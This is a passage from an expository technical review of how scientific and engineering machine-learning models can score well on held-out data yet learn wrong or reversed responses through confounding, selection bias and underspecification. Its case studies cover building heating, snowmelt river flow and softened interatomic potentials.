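The word "confounding" is slightly loose. In the strict sense a confounder is a common cause of the input and the outcome, whereas intensive care here is a consequence of asthma. If someone could give people asthma while the hospital kept its habits, their risk really would fall to 6.0%. A hospital that is deciding whom to send home therefore has to fix the care as well as the disease:

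E[death | do(asthma, no intensive care)] = 15%,
E[death | do(no asthma, no intensive care)] = 10%.

Confounding and selection need different repairs. Adding a column for intensive care would correct the sign for asthma, provided that doctors did not also choose patients by some unrecorded indicator of severity. In the X + Y example, the model already has every variable in the equation for Y except random noise, so the repair requires the missing cases or knowledge of how the filter removed them.

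### Heating that runs because it is cold

Automatic controllers create the same problem, because they set an input in response to conditions that also affect the outcome. Take an invented room whose temperature is

T = O + 2H,

where O is the outdoor temperature and H is the heating power in kilowatts. Each extra kilowatt warms the room by 2 degrees. The controller aims for 20 degrees but makes up only 80% of the difference between the target and the outdoor temperature, so H = 0.4 × (20 − O).

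When it is 10 degrees outside, the heater runs at 4 kilowatts and the room is at 18 degrees. At 0 degrees outside, it runs at 8 kilowatts and the room is at 16. A model trained on the building's logs with heating power as its only input would learn that each extra kilowatt cools the room by 0.5 degrees, when it actually warms it by 2 degrees. A perfect controller would hide the effect, since the room would stay at 20 degrees however much power the heater used.

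Adding the outdoor temperature O as an input removes the confounding, but the model may still learn the wrong relationship. O determines the heating H in every record, so T = O + 2H and T = 16 + 0.2 × O fit the logs equally well, even though the second formula omits heating. As with any missing combination of inputs, only records of new conditions can distinguish the two formulas. Such records could come from a new target temperature, a fault or a deliberate test of the heating.

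Many real thermostats respond to the room temperature, so the outcome also affects the input. A cold room makes the heater run, and the heater warms the room. Logs of such a system contain both effects. Their timing may help separate them, but a model that compares heating and temperature at the same moment will blend them.

### Experiments that plant the bias

Nobody knows the size of the bias in real data, so researchers build known biases into simulated data. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), a synthetic collection of health records for testing AI systems that do research, includes several of the mechanisms above. For confounding, body mass index influences both the severity of a disease and the level of a protein that does not cause the disease. For reverse causation, the disease changes the protein level. For selection, only the 20% of participants with the highest values of a hidden score have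 imaging data. Disease severity and the level of a protein have equal weight in that score, so selection tends to push the association between them downwards, as it does for X and Y.

Older experiments deliberately biased the selection of data to measure the effect on trained models. In *Stable Prediction across Unknown Environments*, Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2018) generated between 1,000 and 4,000 cases with 20 to 80 yes-or-no inputs. Only 40% of the inputs affected the outcome, and the rest were noise. The researchers kept a case with probability r if its noise inputs matched the outcome, and 1 − r otherwise. At the strongest setting, r = 0.85, matching cases were almost six times as likely to be kept as the others.

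Ordinary logistic regression and a version that first compressed the inputs with a neural network both often assigned large effects to the noise inputs. Their errors then varied across test sets as the strength and direction of the selection changed. This is the expected result of selecting on the outcome.

In a further, more surprising experiment, Kuang and colleagues kept cases according to whether the noise inputs matched a quantity calculated from the real causes, so selection depended only on inputs. Among cases with the same real causes, the noise inputs still had no association with the outcome, yet the ordinary models were unstable.

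A later analysis explains how this can happen. Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift*, consider an outcome that depends on the real causes S through a linear part and a curved part g(S), and an analyst who fits only a straight-line model. If selection has made a noise input V correlate with g(S), the model uses V as a substitute for the missing curve. In the simplest case, where V does not correlate with S itself, the coefficient on V settles at

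Cov(V, g(S)) / Var(V),

although its true value is zero. More data would not reduce it. Selection on inputs therefore preserves the relationship in the data, but a model that is too rigid to represent that relationship can still learn a false one. The 2018 outcomes depended on products of inputs, which a plain logistic regression cannot represent, so the same explanation probably applies there. It fits the compressed version less well, since a neural network can represent products, and the small samples may have contributed. (Both papers propose reweighting the cases, which comes up later with the other remedies.)

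Yuan, Park and Lejeune (2022), in *Towards Out of Distribution Generalization for Problems in Mechanics*, planted selection in a problem with real physics. Each case is a square of material made of 784 cells, whose stiffnesses come from an image of a handwritten digit or letter. A simulation stretches the square equally in both directions and calculates the change in its strain energy, which a network has to predict from the stiffnesses. The chance that a case entered the main part of the training data was proportional to

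15^(−5·|y − v|),

where y is the energy and v is the total stiffness of the cells, both in standard deviations from their averages. A case in which the two differ by half a standard deviation was about 870 times less likely to get in than one in which they are equal. This filter supplied 98% of the training data, and a weaker filter in the opposite direction supplied the rest.

The researchers trained 15 copies of each network and averaged their predictions. The typical error (root mean square) was at least twice as large on unselected cases as on held-out cases that had passed through the same filters:

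| Network and images | Held-out error | Error on unselected cases |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network, digits | 11.96 | 29.21 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 5.41 | 13.22 |
| Simple network, letters | 21.05 | 42.42 |
| Convolutional network, letters | 13.68 | 28.27 |

For the simple network on digits, these errors correspond to an R-squared of about 0.92 on held-out cases and 0.62 on unselected ones. On a test set filtered strongly in the opposite direction, the network's error was 29.54, larger than the energies' standard deviation of 22.45, so predicting the average energy for every case would have been more accurate.

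Selection probably does not explain the whole gap, because unselected cases vary more and may be harder to predict. Yuan and colleagues also trained the same two designs on 4,000 digit cases without this filter, which gives a rough idea of how much harder they are. The errors on similar held-out cases were 20.85 and 10.04. The comparison is not exact, because those data covered two ranges of stiffness and the inputs had a different scale. Even so, the networks trained on twice as many filtered cases (8,000) had larger errors on unselected data, at 29.21 and 13.22. The experiment measured prediction errors and not learned responses, so it does not show whether the networks learned the wrong sign for the stiffness of any cell.

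The filter was also hard to see in the inputs. Along the direction in which the stiffness maps vary most, the filtered cases had a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 217, compared with 65 and 211 for the unselected cases.

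## Why does a high overall score not reveal the fault?

A model can score well on held-out cases and still have learned a wrong response, for three reasons. First, the held-out cases can share the bias of the training data. The networks that Yuan and colleagues trained on filtered squares of material looked accurate on held-out cases because those cases had passed through the same filters. Second, the score is an average over all cases, so a large error in a small region barely changes it. Third, models with opposite responses can make the same predictions wherever there are records, so they get the same score.

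### What averaging does to a regional error

Divide the cases into regions, and let w_r be a region's share of the cases and m_r the mean squared error there. Then

R-squared = 1 − Σ w_r·m_r / Var(y).

If the outcomes have a variance of 100 and a model has a mean squared error of 4 everywhere, its R-squared is 0.960. If the error is instead 64 in a region that holds 1% of the cases, the overall mean squared error is 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 64 = 4.60, and R-squared falls to 0.954.

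A mean squared error of 64 in the small region is large enough that the model could have the effect of the input completely reversed. Suppose that in this region y = b·x + e, where the effect of the input, b·x, has a variance of 15 and the noise, e, has a variance of 4. A model that predicts −b·x makes an error of 2b·x + e, whose mean square is 4 × 15 + 4 = 64. The outcomes in the region have a variance of only 15 + 4 = 19, so the model's R-squared there is 1 − 64/19, or about −2.4.

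A separate score for the region would therefore expose the fault, but the developer would have to know which region to check. Only about ten of every 1,000 held-out cases would come from that region. The overall score of 0.954 does not reveal the fault because nobody knows it should have been 0.960.

A regional fault can affect AUC even less, because AUC is calculated over pairs of patients, one who died and one who survived. If a region holds 1% of each group, both patients come from it in only 0.01% of pairs. Reversing the order of risk inside the region, so that its own AUC drops from 0.85 to 0.15, would lower the overall AUC by 0.00007. The pneumonia model's fault affects more pairs, because it also ranks patients over 100 as lower risk than patients of 80. But only 28 of the 5,000 patients are in the affected range, so only about 1% of pairs include one.

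Squared error helps reveal a fault when the errors are very large. Missing a river's flow by 50 mm once counts as much as 2,500 misses of 1 mm. Li and colleagues write that the largest floods carry little weight in squared-error scores because they are rare, but one badly missed flood can lower the score a good deal. A wrong response among modest outcomes does not lower it that much.

### Held-out cases with the same bias

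Developers usually choose the held-out cases at random from the collection, so whatever filter shaped the training data has shaped these cases too. Take the earlier population in which Y = 0.3X + e and the data contain only cases with X + Y above 0. The least-squares line through the kept cases has a slope of −0.21. Its mean squared error compares with that of the true relationship as follows:

| Tested on | Fitted line, slope −0.21 | True relationship, 0.3X |
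|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases that passed the filter | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| The whole population | 1.92 | 1.00 |

A developer who compared the two on held-out cases would reject the true relationship by a wide margin. Adding the best possible constant to the true relationship would lower its held-out error only to 0.76.

Developers also use held-out scores to set options such as the penalty on large weights, and this can make a model rely more on an input that has no effect. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies ridge regression, which minimises squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. In the paper's setting, the outcome depends only on a core part of the input, such as a boat in a picture, while a spurious part, such as the blue background, correlates with it. The paper measures reliance on the spurious part by replacing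 the core part with an unrelated one and checking whether the output still varies with the original outcome.

With no penalty and more cases than inputs, the expected reliance is zero. The penalty λ that gives the lowest held-out error provably lies in a range where the reliance is positive and still rising with λ.

Let two inputs, x and v, each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and let the outcome equal x. With a penalty of λ = 0.1 and unlimited data, ridge regression gives x a weight of 0.725 and v a weight of 0.225, although v has no effect on the outcome. This happens because ridge regression penalizes the sum of squared weights, which is smaller for two moderate weights than for one large weight. Since v is nearly a copy of x, splitting the weight between them reduces accuracy only slightly. When data are few and noisy, a penalty often reduces held-out error, so a developer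 who tunes by that score will choose to use a penalty.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes the same difficulty for image classifiers. Test sets often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so a model that relies on them still has high accuracy. In the paper's experiments, the validation sets also had too few cases that went against the correlation to choose between models reliably. Splitting the data by hospital, place or period (blocked cross-validation, covered later) helps only if the bias differs between the blocks.

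### Equal scores, opposite responses

When two inputs are equal in every record, as in the earlier example, the models f = x₁ and f = 2x₂ − x₁ get the same result on any score, yet they respond to x₁ in opposite directions. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalises the smallest test that can decide between two such models. Here, one case with different inputs is enough, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where the models predict 1 and −1.

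Real inputs are rarely identical. If the true relationship is x₁ plus noise, the reversed model has an extra squared error of 4·Var(x₁ − x₂). With an outcome variance of 100 and a noise variance of 4, a correlation of 0.999 between the inputs lowers its R-squared from 0.960 to 0.952, which is easy to miss. A correlation of 0.99 lowers it to 0.883. A high score therefore hides a full reversal only if the inputs are almost identical. A model that uses only x₂ has a quarter of this extra error, so it still scores 0.941 at a correlation of 0.99.

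*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) makes this a general argument about how developers choose models. It calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally strong held-out scores. If those models behave differently elsewhere, a developer who looks only at the score chooses among them arbitrarily. The statistician Leo Breiman had already observed in 2001 that many different models can fit the same data equally well, as *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) recounts. He named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts.

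One of their experiments closely resembles the two-input example. It uses linear models to predict the pressure inside a person's eye from genetic variants, with data from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Many variants nearly always occur together, so researchers commonly group them into clusters and use one variant from each. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models that used different representatives of the same clusters. The models performed about equally well on held-out British participants, but their performance varied far more on participants classed as non-British. A model's rank on one group was only weakly related to its rank on the other (rank correlation 0.135, 95% confidence interval 0.070 to 0.20). The model that used a standard rule for choosing variants did slightly better than the others on the British data but no better on the non-British data.

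In another experiment, they trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual settings, the standard deviation was 0.2 points, much closer to that for ordinary images.

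These two experiments measure accuracy, but a third comes closer to measuring learned responses. Researchers trained 15 recurrent networks to predict acute kidney injury from the records of 703,782 American patients, varying the random seed and the type of recurrent unit. On held-out data the networks had similar scores, between 34.59 and 36.61 on a scale based on precision and recall. When the researchers shifted the recorded time of day and deleted blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, the scores fell and varied more. Two networks that differed only in their seed changed their decisions mostly for different patients or at different times. Another network, trained without any time stamps, had the same held-out performance, so a network did not need to use the time of day to predict accurately.

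A model can be underspecified even if its equations are correct. D'Amour and colleagues show this with a standard epidemic model, in which infected people transmit a disease at rate β and stay infectious for D days on average. Early cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that difference. If the growth rate is 0.1 per day, then β = 0.3 with D = 5 and β = 0.15 with D = 20 fit equally well. Yet the first pair implies that about 6% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second implies 30%. The pairs also give different predictions if people halve their contacts, which halves β. The growth rate falls to −0.05 with the first pair, so the epidemic shrinks, but only to 0.025 with the second, so it keeps growing.

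Retraining a model with several seeds gives a rough indication of where a fault comes from. D'Amour and colleagues point out that identically trained models should all share a fault caused by biased data, whereas underspecification makes them differ. Agreement does not prove that a response is right, or even that the data determine it. For example, decision trees give constant predictions beyond the range of the data, whatever their seed. D'Amour and colleagues also acknowledge that changing the seed explores only a small part of the set of equally good models.

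Later work mostly supports their argument. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) trained 100 models for each of several sources of randomness, such as the order of the training cases. It found that their accuracies were close but warns that such models may still behave differently. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 finding by Brunet and colleagues that explanations of models with nearly identical accuracy could give the same input opposite signs.

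*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that models close to the best remain close to the best if the distribution of inputs changes only slightly. This is somewhat reassuring, and it is compatible with the earlier experiments because heavy pixelation is a large change. But the theorem concerns overall performance, so a model can remain close to the best and still have a reversed response in 1% of cases.

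### A river model that loses 15% of its water

Underspecification can also hide a violated conservation law. In a synthetic experiment, Li and colleagues fitted two simple river models to the same daily runoff record. One conserves water, while the other sends 15% of its incoming water to a sink that never appears in its outputs. The models' Nash-Sutcliffe efficiencies, which use the same formula as R-squared, were 0.97 and 0.93 respectively. A widely cited guideline rates anything above 0.75 as very good.

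With 1,000 mm of rain a year, the leak would add up to 1.5 metres of water over a decade. The researchers fitted the models only to river flow, so the leaking model could make up for some of its loss, for example by evaporating too little.

Squaring also makes a steady shortfall look small. If a model's flow is too low by a fraction k every day but otherwise perfect, its efficiency falls short of 1 by

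k²·(1 + 1/c²),

where c is the standard deviation of the true flow divided by its mean. With k = 0.15 and c = 1, the loss is only 0.045.

The model that conserves water scores higher than the leaking one, so Li and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they conclude that the score cannot separate the two. But a developer who had fitted only the leaking model would see a score of 0.93 and have no obvious reason to doubt it. Li and colleagues mention no held-out period, so both scores may describe only the fit to the calibration record. A held-out score would probably not reveal the leak either, since the model would lose water at the same rate in later years.

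### When a search chooses the inputs

An overall score weights each region of inputs by its share of the held-out cases. This is misleading when someone uses the model to choose inputs, because the choices can fall in a rare region far more often than the held-out cases do. For example, an optimiser might screen thousands of designs for the best predicted performance, or a controller might try out heating settings on the model before applying one.

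*WingBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that search for better designs, explains why with the *optimiser's curse*, which Smith and Winkler described in 2006. Write the predicted score of design i as

s_i = y_i + ε_i,

where y_i is its true score and ε_i is an error that averages zero whatever the true score. A search that keeps the highest s_i favours designs with high true scores, but also designs with large positive errors. On average it therefore overestimates the winner, and the overestimate grows with the number of designs and the variance of the errors. If all the designs are equally good and their errors are independent and normal, the winner's expected error is 1.5 standard deviations with ten designs, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000.

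Larger errors in the sparse region make the search favour designs from there. Suppose the typical errors in the R-squared example, 2 in the dense region and 8 in the region with 1% of cases, are entirely the model's own. Among 1,000 equally good designs, about ten lie in the sparse region, yet the design with the best prediction comes from there about 90% of the time. With 10,000 designs, it almost always does. Real errors tend to be similar for similar designs, so a real search has fewer independent chances to find an error that makes a design look better than it is, but it still favours the sparse region.

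The cost depends on the errors at just two designs. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) measures *regret*, the true value of the best design minus the true value of the chosen one. Write f for the true value, f̂ for the prediction, x* for the best design and x̂ for the chosen one. The chosen design has the highest prediction, so f̂(x̂) ≥ f̂(x*), and therefore

f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ [f(x*) − f̂(x*)] + [f̂(x̂) − f(x̂)].

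The first bracket is how much the model undervalues the best design, and the second is how much it overvalues the chosen one. The average error does not appear in the expression. *Online Surrogate Repair* (2026), which adds accurate evaluations to a fast approximate model during a search, therefore measures overall error and regret separately.

Engineers describe the problem in several kinds of design work. *HFORD* (2026), on components for millimetre-wave chips, uses the term "optimization illusion" for cases where a fast model with good held-out accuracy predicts that a design meets its target, but a full electromagnetic simulation shows that it misses badly. *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (2026), on power electronics, reports that optimisers exploited the model's errors at the edges of the design space, although it calls its evidence on ceramic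 stress only indicative. Two rounds of extra simulations of the designs the optimisers had favoured removed most of the model's error for the designs that best balanced competing goals, but did not produce a design with lower ceramic stress than those already in the database.

*Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design* (2026) compared design searches that relied on a fast model alone with searches that used an accurate solver. The fast model gave much worse results for designs that block a band of frequencies, but about equally good results for designs that pass one. Sparse data may explain the difference. The paper suggests that passing designs are more common in the design space, so the search for them could stay within what the training data covered.

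A search does not always do so badly. *Learning-Augmented Optimization for Strategic Two-Echelon Spare Parts Network Design* (2026) compared the fast model's predictions with exact calculations for 300 candidates generated by a search. R-squared was 0.84 and the rank correlation was 0.91. Accuracy fell for the extreme candidates that the optimiser tended to choose, but the model still ranked them well. It also tended to undervalue them, the opposite of what the optimiser's curse predicts. A search mainly needs the right order, so such errors may do little harm. They could still do damage elsewhere, but this result is evidence against assuming that every optimiser will be misled.

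### Is an error on 1% of cases tolerable?

An R-squared of 0.954 instead of 0.960 is a fair measure of the harm a fault does if the model only makes forecasts, new cases arrive in the same proportions as the held-out ones, and the harm from an error grows with its square. Under these conditions, the fault may not be worth finding.

The sparse region's share of cases can grow, however. If it rises from 1% to 20%, as might happen with extreme rain in a warming climate, the mean squared error in the example rises from 4.6 to 16. If an optimiser draws 90% of its choices from the region, the error rises to 58. With the same outcome variance of 100, R-squared would then be 0.42. This figure doesn't account for the optimiser's tendency to select cases where the model's error makes the outcome look better than it is.

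The harm from an error need not be proportional to its square either. Sending home a patient who then dies is much worse than keeping a healthy patient in hospital, but the score gives equal weight to errors of the same size in either direction. A region with 1% of the cases accounts for half of the total harm if the average harm per case is about 100 times as great there as elsewhere. The errors also affect the same people each time, such as patients over 100 years old.

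Developers may also not have to tolerate the fault. D'Amour and colleagues argue that when underspecification is the main problem, developers can add requirements that rule out the wrong responses without reducing held-out accuracy, because some of the equally accurate models already meet those requirements. A fault that comes from biased data is harder to remove without losing accuracy. In the X + Y example, replacing the fitted line with the true relationship raises the held-out error from 0.61 to 1.00, so a developer who chooses the model with the best score will keep the wrong sign.

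## In which scientific and engineering models has the fault been documented?

Researchers have documented wrong learned responses in models of buildings, rivers, materials and proteins. In each case below, they gave models that scored well inputs for which physics determines the direction or size of the response, and the models responded differently. These tests leave little doubt that most of the responses are wrong. The causes are less certain, and the studies of materials come closest to testing whether sparse or biased data caused the errors.

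### Room temperatures that barely respond to heating

A model that helps a building controller choose the heating has to predict how the heating will affect room temperatures. In *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks*, Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2022) trained such models on data from an apartment in Dübendorf, Switzerland, with a living room between two bedrooms. Hot water in ceiling panels heats the rooms in winter, and cold water cools them in summer. After removing incomplete measurements, they had more than 80,000 records at 15-minute intervals from three years of data. Each model had to predict the temperatures of all three rooms over three days, given the weather, the time, and the heating or cooling power.

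The table gives the average error over more than 750 held-out sequences. (The researchers also used the held-out data to choose the networks' final weights, so the networks' errors may look slightly better than they should.)

| Model | Average error | Learned response to heating |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.27 °C | almost none, sometimes reversed |
| Linear model with Kalman filtering | 1.35 °C | reversed in the living room |
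| LSTM with a physics penalty | 1.37 °C | almost none, sometimes reversed |
| Simple heat-flow equations | 1.79 °C | right sign, very small |
| The same equations plus a correcting network | 1.79 °C | larger, often reversed |

To find the learned responses, the researchers switched off the power in two rooms and varied it in the third, a bedroom. They gave that room the heating it had received in March 2021, then the same amount of cooling, then neither. Heating should warm the bedroom, and some of the heat should spread through the wall to the living room and later to the other bedroom. But the LSTM's three forecasts were almost identical in every room. At some points it even predicted a lower temperature with heating than with cooling, most noticeably in the living room near the start.

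The physics penalty was supposed to prevent this by increasing the training loss whenever more heating, or warmer weather, lowered the predicted final temperature. Di Natale and colleagues then calculated more than two million responses of the predicted temperature to heating and weather for each network. The penalty had made the responses smaller, but the share with the wrong sign was the same as without it.

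The correcting network had the most visible fault, since it often predicted warmer rooms under cooling than under heating, but it was also one of the two least accurate models. The linear model with Kalman filtering is a better example of an accurate model with a reversed sign. Its error was close to the LSTM's, but it had a negative weight on the living room's heating power, implying that heating the room would cool it.

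These errors matter most when a controller uses the model to set the heating. If the model predicts the same temperature with and without heating, a controller that minimises energy use will switch the heating off.

The likely cause is the same as in the invented room described earlier, where the outdoor temperature determined the heating power in every record. Several controllers ran the apartment over the three years, but they all aimed for a comfortable temperature, so they reacted to the weather in similar ways. Windows also cover the apartment's entire east side, so the indoor temperature depends heavily on the sun. Di Natale and colleagues suspect that the networks learned how the room and its controller behave together, and so could predict the temperature from the weather without using the heating power.

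Two of their results support this. The heat-flow equations also attributed very little effect to heating, although they have few parameters and the researchers had forced the sign to be right. This suggests that the records contain little information about what heating does. And a network whose design guarantees the right sign had an error of only 1.17 to 1.25 °C, so a model did not need the wrong response to predict these data well. (How such networks work comes later.)

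Still, nobody ran the direct test of varying the heating independently of the weather and retraining the models. The published comparison of responses also shows only one training run of each network. The LSTM's error was similar across five random seeds (mean 1.33 °C, standard deviation 0.04 °C), but D'Amour and colleagues showed that models with similar errors can respond differently.

### A spring flood without snow

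Snow makes a river harder to model because it stores water for months. Yokoo, Ishida and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict the daily flow of the Ishikari River in northern Japan, where much of the winter's precipitation stays on the ground until spring (*Capabilities of Deep Learning Models on Learning Physical Relationships*, 2021). Its inputs were the previous 365 days of basin-average precipitation and air temperature. They trained it 100 times from different random starting weights on data from 1998 to 2009 and kept the most accurate version, which had a Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency of 0.80 on test data from 2013 to 2015.

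They then gave the network a normal year of temperatures with no precipitation. A real river would still carry some groundwater, but it could not have a snowmelt flood. But the network predicted low flow in winter and a rapid rise in spring to a peak of 558 cubic metres per second, roughly half the typical spring flow of about 1,100 in the training years.

Every year in the training data had both a snowpack and a spring thaw, so a network can predict much of the flood from the rise in temperature alone. To learn that melting requires snow, the network would need data from a year with a thaw but little or no snow, which is another missing combination of inputs.

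The researchers also raised or lowered all the temperatures by about 2 °C, still with no precipitation. Warming increased the predicted winter flow and reduced the spring flow, as happens in a real snowy basin when more of the snow melts early. The network could therefore show the right response to warming even though there was no snow to melt.

In a second experiment, the researchers supplied the same amount of precipitation on each of the 160 days of the snow season and none for the rest of the year. The extra flow in the table is the increase in annual flow compared with the year without precipitation.

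| Winter precipitation per day | Spring peak (m³/s) | Water added (km³) | Extra flow (km³) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 663 | 2.08 | 0.35 | 17% |
| 2 mm | 881 | 4.16 | 1.12 | 27% |
| 3 mm | 1,185 | 6.24 | 2.43 | 39% |
| 4 mm | 1,129 | 8.32 | 2.67 | 32% |
| 5 mm | slightly lower | 10.40 | 2.83 | 27% |

In the training years, about 87% of all precipitation reached the river. In the experiment, the share never exceeded 39%. Raising precipitation from 3 to 5 mm a day added 4.16 km³ of water but only 0.40 km³ of predicted flow. Yokoo and colleagues conclude that the network does not conserve mass.

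The comparison with 87% is a little unfair, because with no rain from spring to autumn, dry soil would absorb some of the meltwater and a smaller share should reach the river. But dry soil cannot explain why the predicted spring peak shrinks as winter precipitation rises from 3 to 4 mm a day. The model reverses the sign of this relationship within the range of its training data, where the winter average varied from 2.4 to 4.3 mm a day.

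At 3 mm a day, close to an average winter, the predicted peak was about right because the false flood from the temperature and the weak response to snow roughly cancelled out. This helps explain how the network could score well.

Yokoo and colleagues attribute the reversal to the lack of any information about conservation in the training. They did not test whether sparse data caused it, but that is plausible, because 1998 to 2009 includes only eleven complete winters, and few of them can have been near the wet end of the range. They acknowledge that their results come from a single network on a single river. The experiments also used artificial years unlike anything in the records.

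There is some evidence on the other side. Yokoo and colleagues cite earlier work by Kratzert and colleagues, who found that one of the internal numbers in an LSTM rose and fell like a snowpack. However, a number that follows the seasons would look much the same in ordinary years, so this does not show that the network was tracking the amount of snow. They also cite a similar failure with lakes: Jia and colleagues found that an LSTM's predicted changes in lake temperature did not match the energy flowing in and out. (The 2026 tests by Li and colleagues, covered later, put river models through comparable checks.)

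### Forces between atoms that are too weak

Chemists can calculate the energy of an arrangement of atoms with density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method that is accurate but slow. An interatomic potential is a faster model that predicts this energy from the atoms' positions and types. "Universal" potentials cover most of the periodic table, and researchers use them to study materials such as battery electrolytes.

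One can picture the energy as a landscape in which each stable arrangement is at the bottom of a valley. The force on an atom is the downhill slope. The *curvature* measures how quickly the slope steepens as the atom moves away from the bottom. For a small displacement x of an atom of mass m,

energy = E₀ + ½·k·x²,
force = −k·x,
vibration frequency = √(k/m) / 2π,

where k is the curvature. Suppose that a model learns a curvature of 0.8k. Its forces will be 20% too small, and so will the energy needed to move the atom a given distance. The atom will also vibrate about 11% too slowly, since √0.8 is 0.89. Physicists call this *softening*, and in the terms used here it is a response of the wrong size.

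*Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning* (Deng, Choi and colleagues, 2024) documents the fault in three universal potentials, M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0. All three were trained on data from the Materials Project, a public database of DFT calculations. Most of these calculations start from a rough guess at a crystal's structure and move the atoms until they settle, so the recorded structures are mostly near an energy minimum. Structures with migrating atoms, surfaces or gaps in the crystal have higher energies, and the training data contain few examples of them.

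The researchers compared the potentials with DFT in these less familiar conditions:

- *Surfaces and defects.* All three potentials underestimated the energy of most of the 147 surfaces tested, and of most crystal defects such as missing atoms.
- *Vibrations.* For more than 90% of 229 compounds, the highest vibration frequency was too low.
- *Mixtures.* The energies of mixed calcium and magnesium oxides were too low, so the potentials would predict that the two oxides mix at too low a temperature.
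- *Moving ions.* The potentials underestimated most of the energy barriers that magnesium ions must cross to move through a crystal, with average errors between 0.30 and 0.49 electronvolts (eV).

The errors in the barriers have large effects in practice because an ion's rate of crossing a barrier is proportional to exp(−barrier/kT), where kT, the thermal energy, is about 0.026 eV at room temperature. If a barrier is 0.30 eV too low, the predicted rate is about 100,000 times too high.

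For a broader test, Deng and colleagues took 1,000 compounds that were not in the training data and simulated them at 1,000 kelvin to push the atoms away from their resting positions. For each compound, they plotted each potential's forces against the DFT forces and fitted a line. The slope was below 1 for more than 90% of the compounds with all three potentials.

A slope below 1 is not enough to prove softening, because, as described earlier, unexplained variation can flatten such a plot even when a model is well calibrated. But in that case, multiplying all the predicted forces by a constant above 1 should make them less accurate, and here it made them more accurate. The last two rows of this table show the improvement for one compound, Li₂B₃PO₈:

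| | M3GNet | CHGNet | MACE-MP-0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training structures | 188,300 | 1.58 million | 1.58 million |
| Parameters | 227,500 | 412,500 | 4.69 million |
| Average error in magnesium-ion barriers, across 110 structures (eV) | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Average force error, Li₂B₃PO₈ (eV/Å) | 0.220 | 0.190 | 0.176 |
| Force error after rescaling, Li₂B₃PO₈ (eV/Å) | 0.184 | 0.162 | 0.155 |

Noisy inputs are not a plausible explanation either, because a DFT calculation uses exactly the atomic positions that the potential receives.

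Deng and colleagues attribute the softening to sampling biased towards structures near equilibrium. This is selection on inputs, since structures enter the data according to their atomic positions, and it leaves the high-energy region sparse. Sparse data would explain errors in this region, but not why nearly all of them have the same sign. One possible reason is the drift towards the training average that Rocha and colleagues discuss, since the average force is close to zero.

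The best evidence for this cause comes from changing the training data. GNoME, a potential from Google DeepMind, was strongly softened when trained on M3GNet's dataset, and less so, but still softened, when trained on 89 million structures. A new version of M3GNet trained on a better spread of structures was also less softened. Network size seems to matter too. MACE-MP-0 and CHGNet were trained on the same 1.58 million structures, but MACE-MP-0, which has about 11 times as many parameters, was less softened. A larger version of CHGNet also improved.

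### Correcting the potentials with a little more data

If a potential's forces are all too small by about the same factor, a single number can correct them:

corrected energy = c × predicted energy.

Multiplying the predicted energy by a factor c also multiplies every force by c, since the force is the slope of the energy. Deng and colleagues estimated c for CHGNet from one high-energy arrangement of Li₂B₃PO₈. On other arrangements of the same compound, the slope of the force plot rose from 0.859 to 0.965 and the average error fell from 0.190 to 0.166 eV/Å. Retraining all of CHGNet's parameters on ten arrangements reduced the error to 0.125 eV/Å.

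The result shows that much of the error is systematic, but one arrangement did not repair CHGNet for every material. The researchers took c from the same compound they tested it on. Across the 1,000 compounds, they estimate that rescaling each one separately would remove only about 15% of the force error.

More data also helps less if the softened potential is used to choose which structures to add. In *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning*, Wong and Yang (2026) adapted MACE-MP-0b to a liquid mixture of choline chloride and citric acid with dissolved cobalt and lithium. The potential's training data consisted of solid crystals and contained neither of the liquid's two main ingredients.

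The researchers compared two ways of collecting 50 new structures. In the first, they ran five simulations of the liquid with the original potential, used DFT to calculate the correct energies and forces for structures from those simulations, and retrained the potential once on all of them. In the second, they retrained the potential after each simulation and used the new version to run the next. Both methods used the same amount of simulated time.

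On 22 separate test structures, the original potential had a typical energy error of 21.2 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom. Retraining it once reduced the error to 10.2 meV per atom, and retraining it repeatedly reduced the error to 5.8. Adding more structures from the original potential did not help, since the error was already 10.3 with the first ten.

In a longer simulation, the potential that had been retrained only once also produced false chemical reactions, in which chlorine pulled hydrogen away from oxygen. For the first 6 nanoseconds, it placed three chlorine atoms around cobalt instead of the expected four. No bonds broke with the potential that had been retrained repeatedly.

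Wong and Yang attribute the difference to the structures in the new data. In simulations with the original potential, the lengths of the bonds between oxygen and hydrogen vary too much, as expected if the bonds were too soft. DFT gives the right energies for these structures, but the softening has biased the sample meant to correct it, so too few of the structures resemble those that the real liquid would form.

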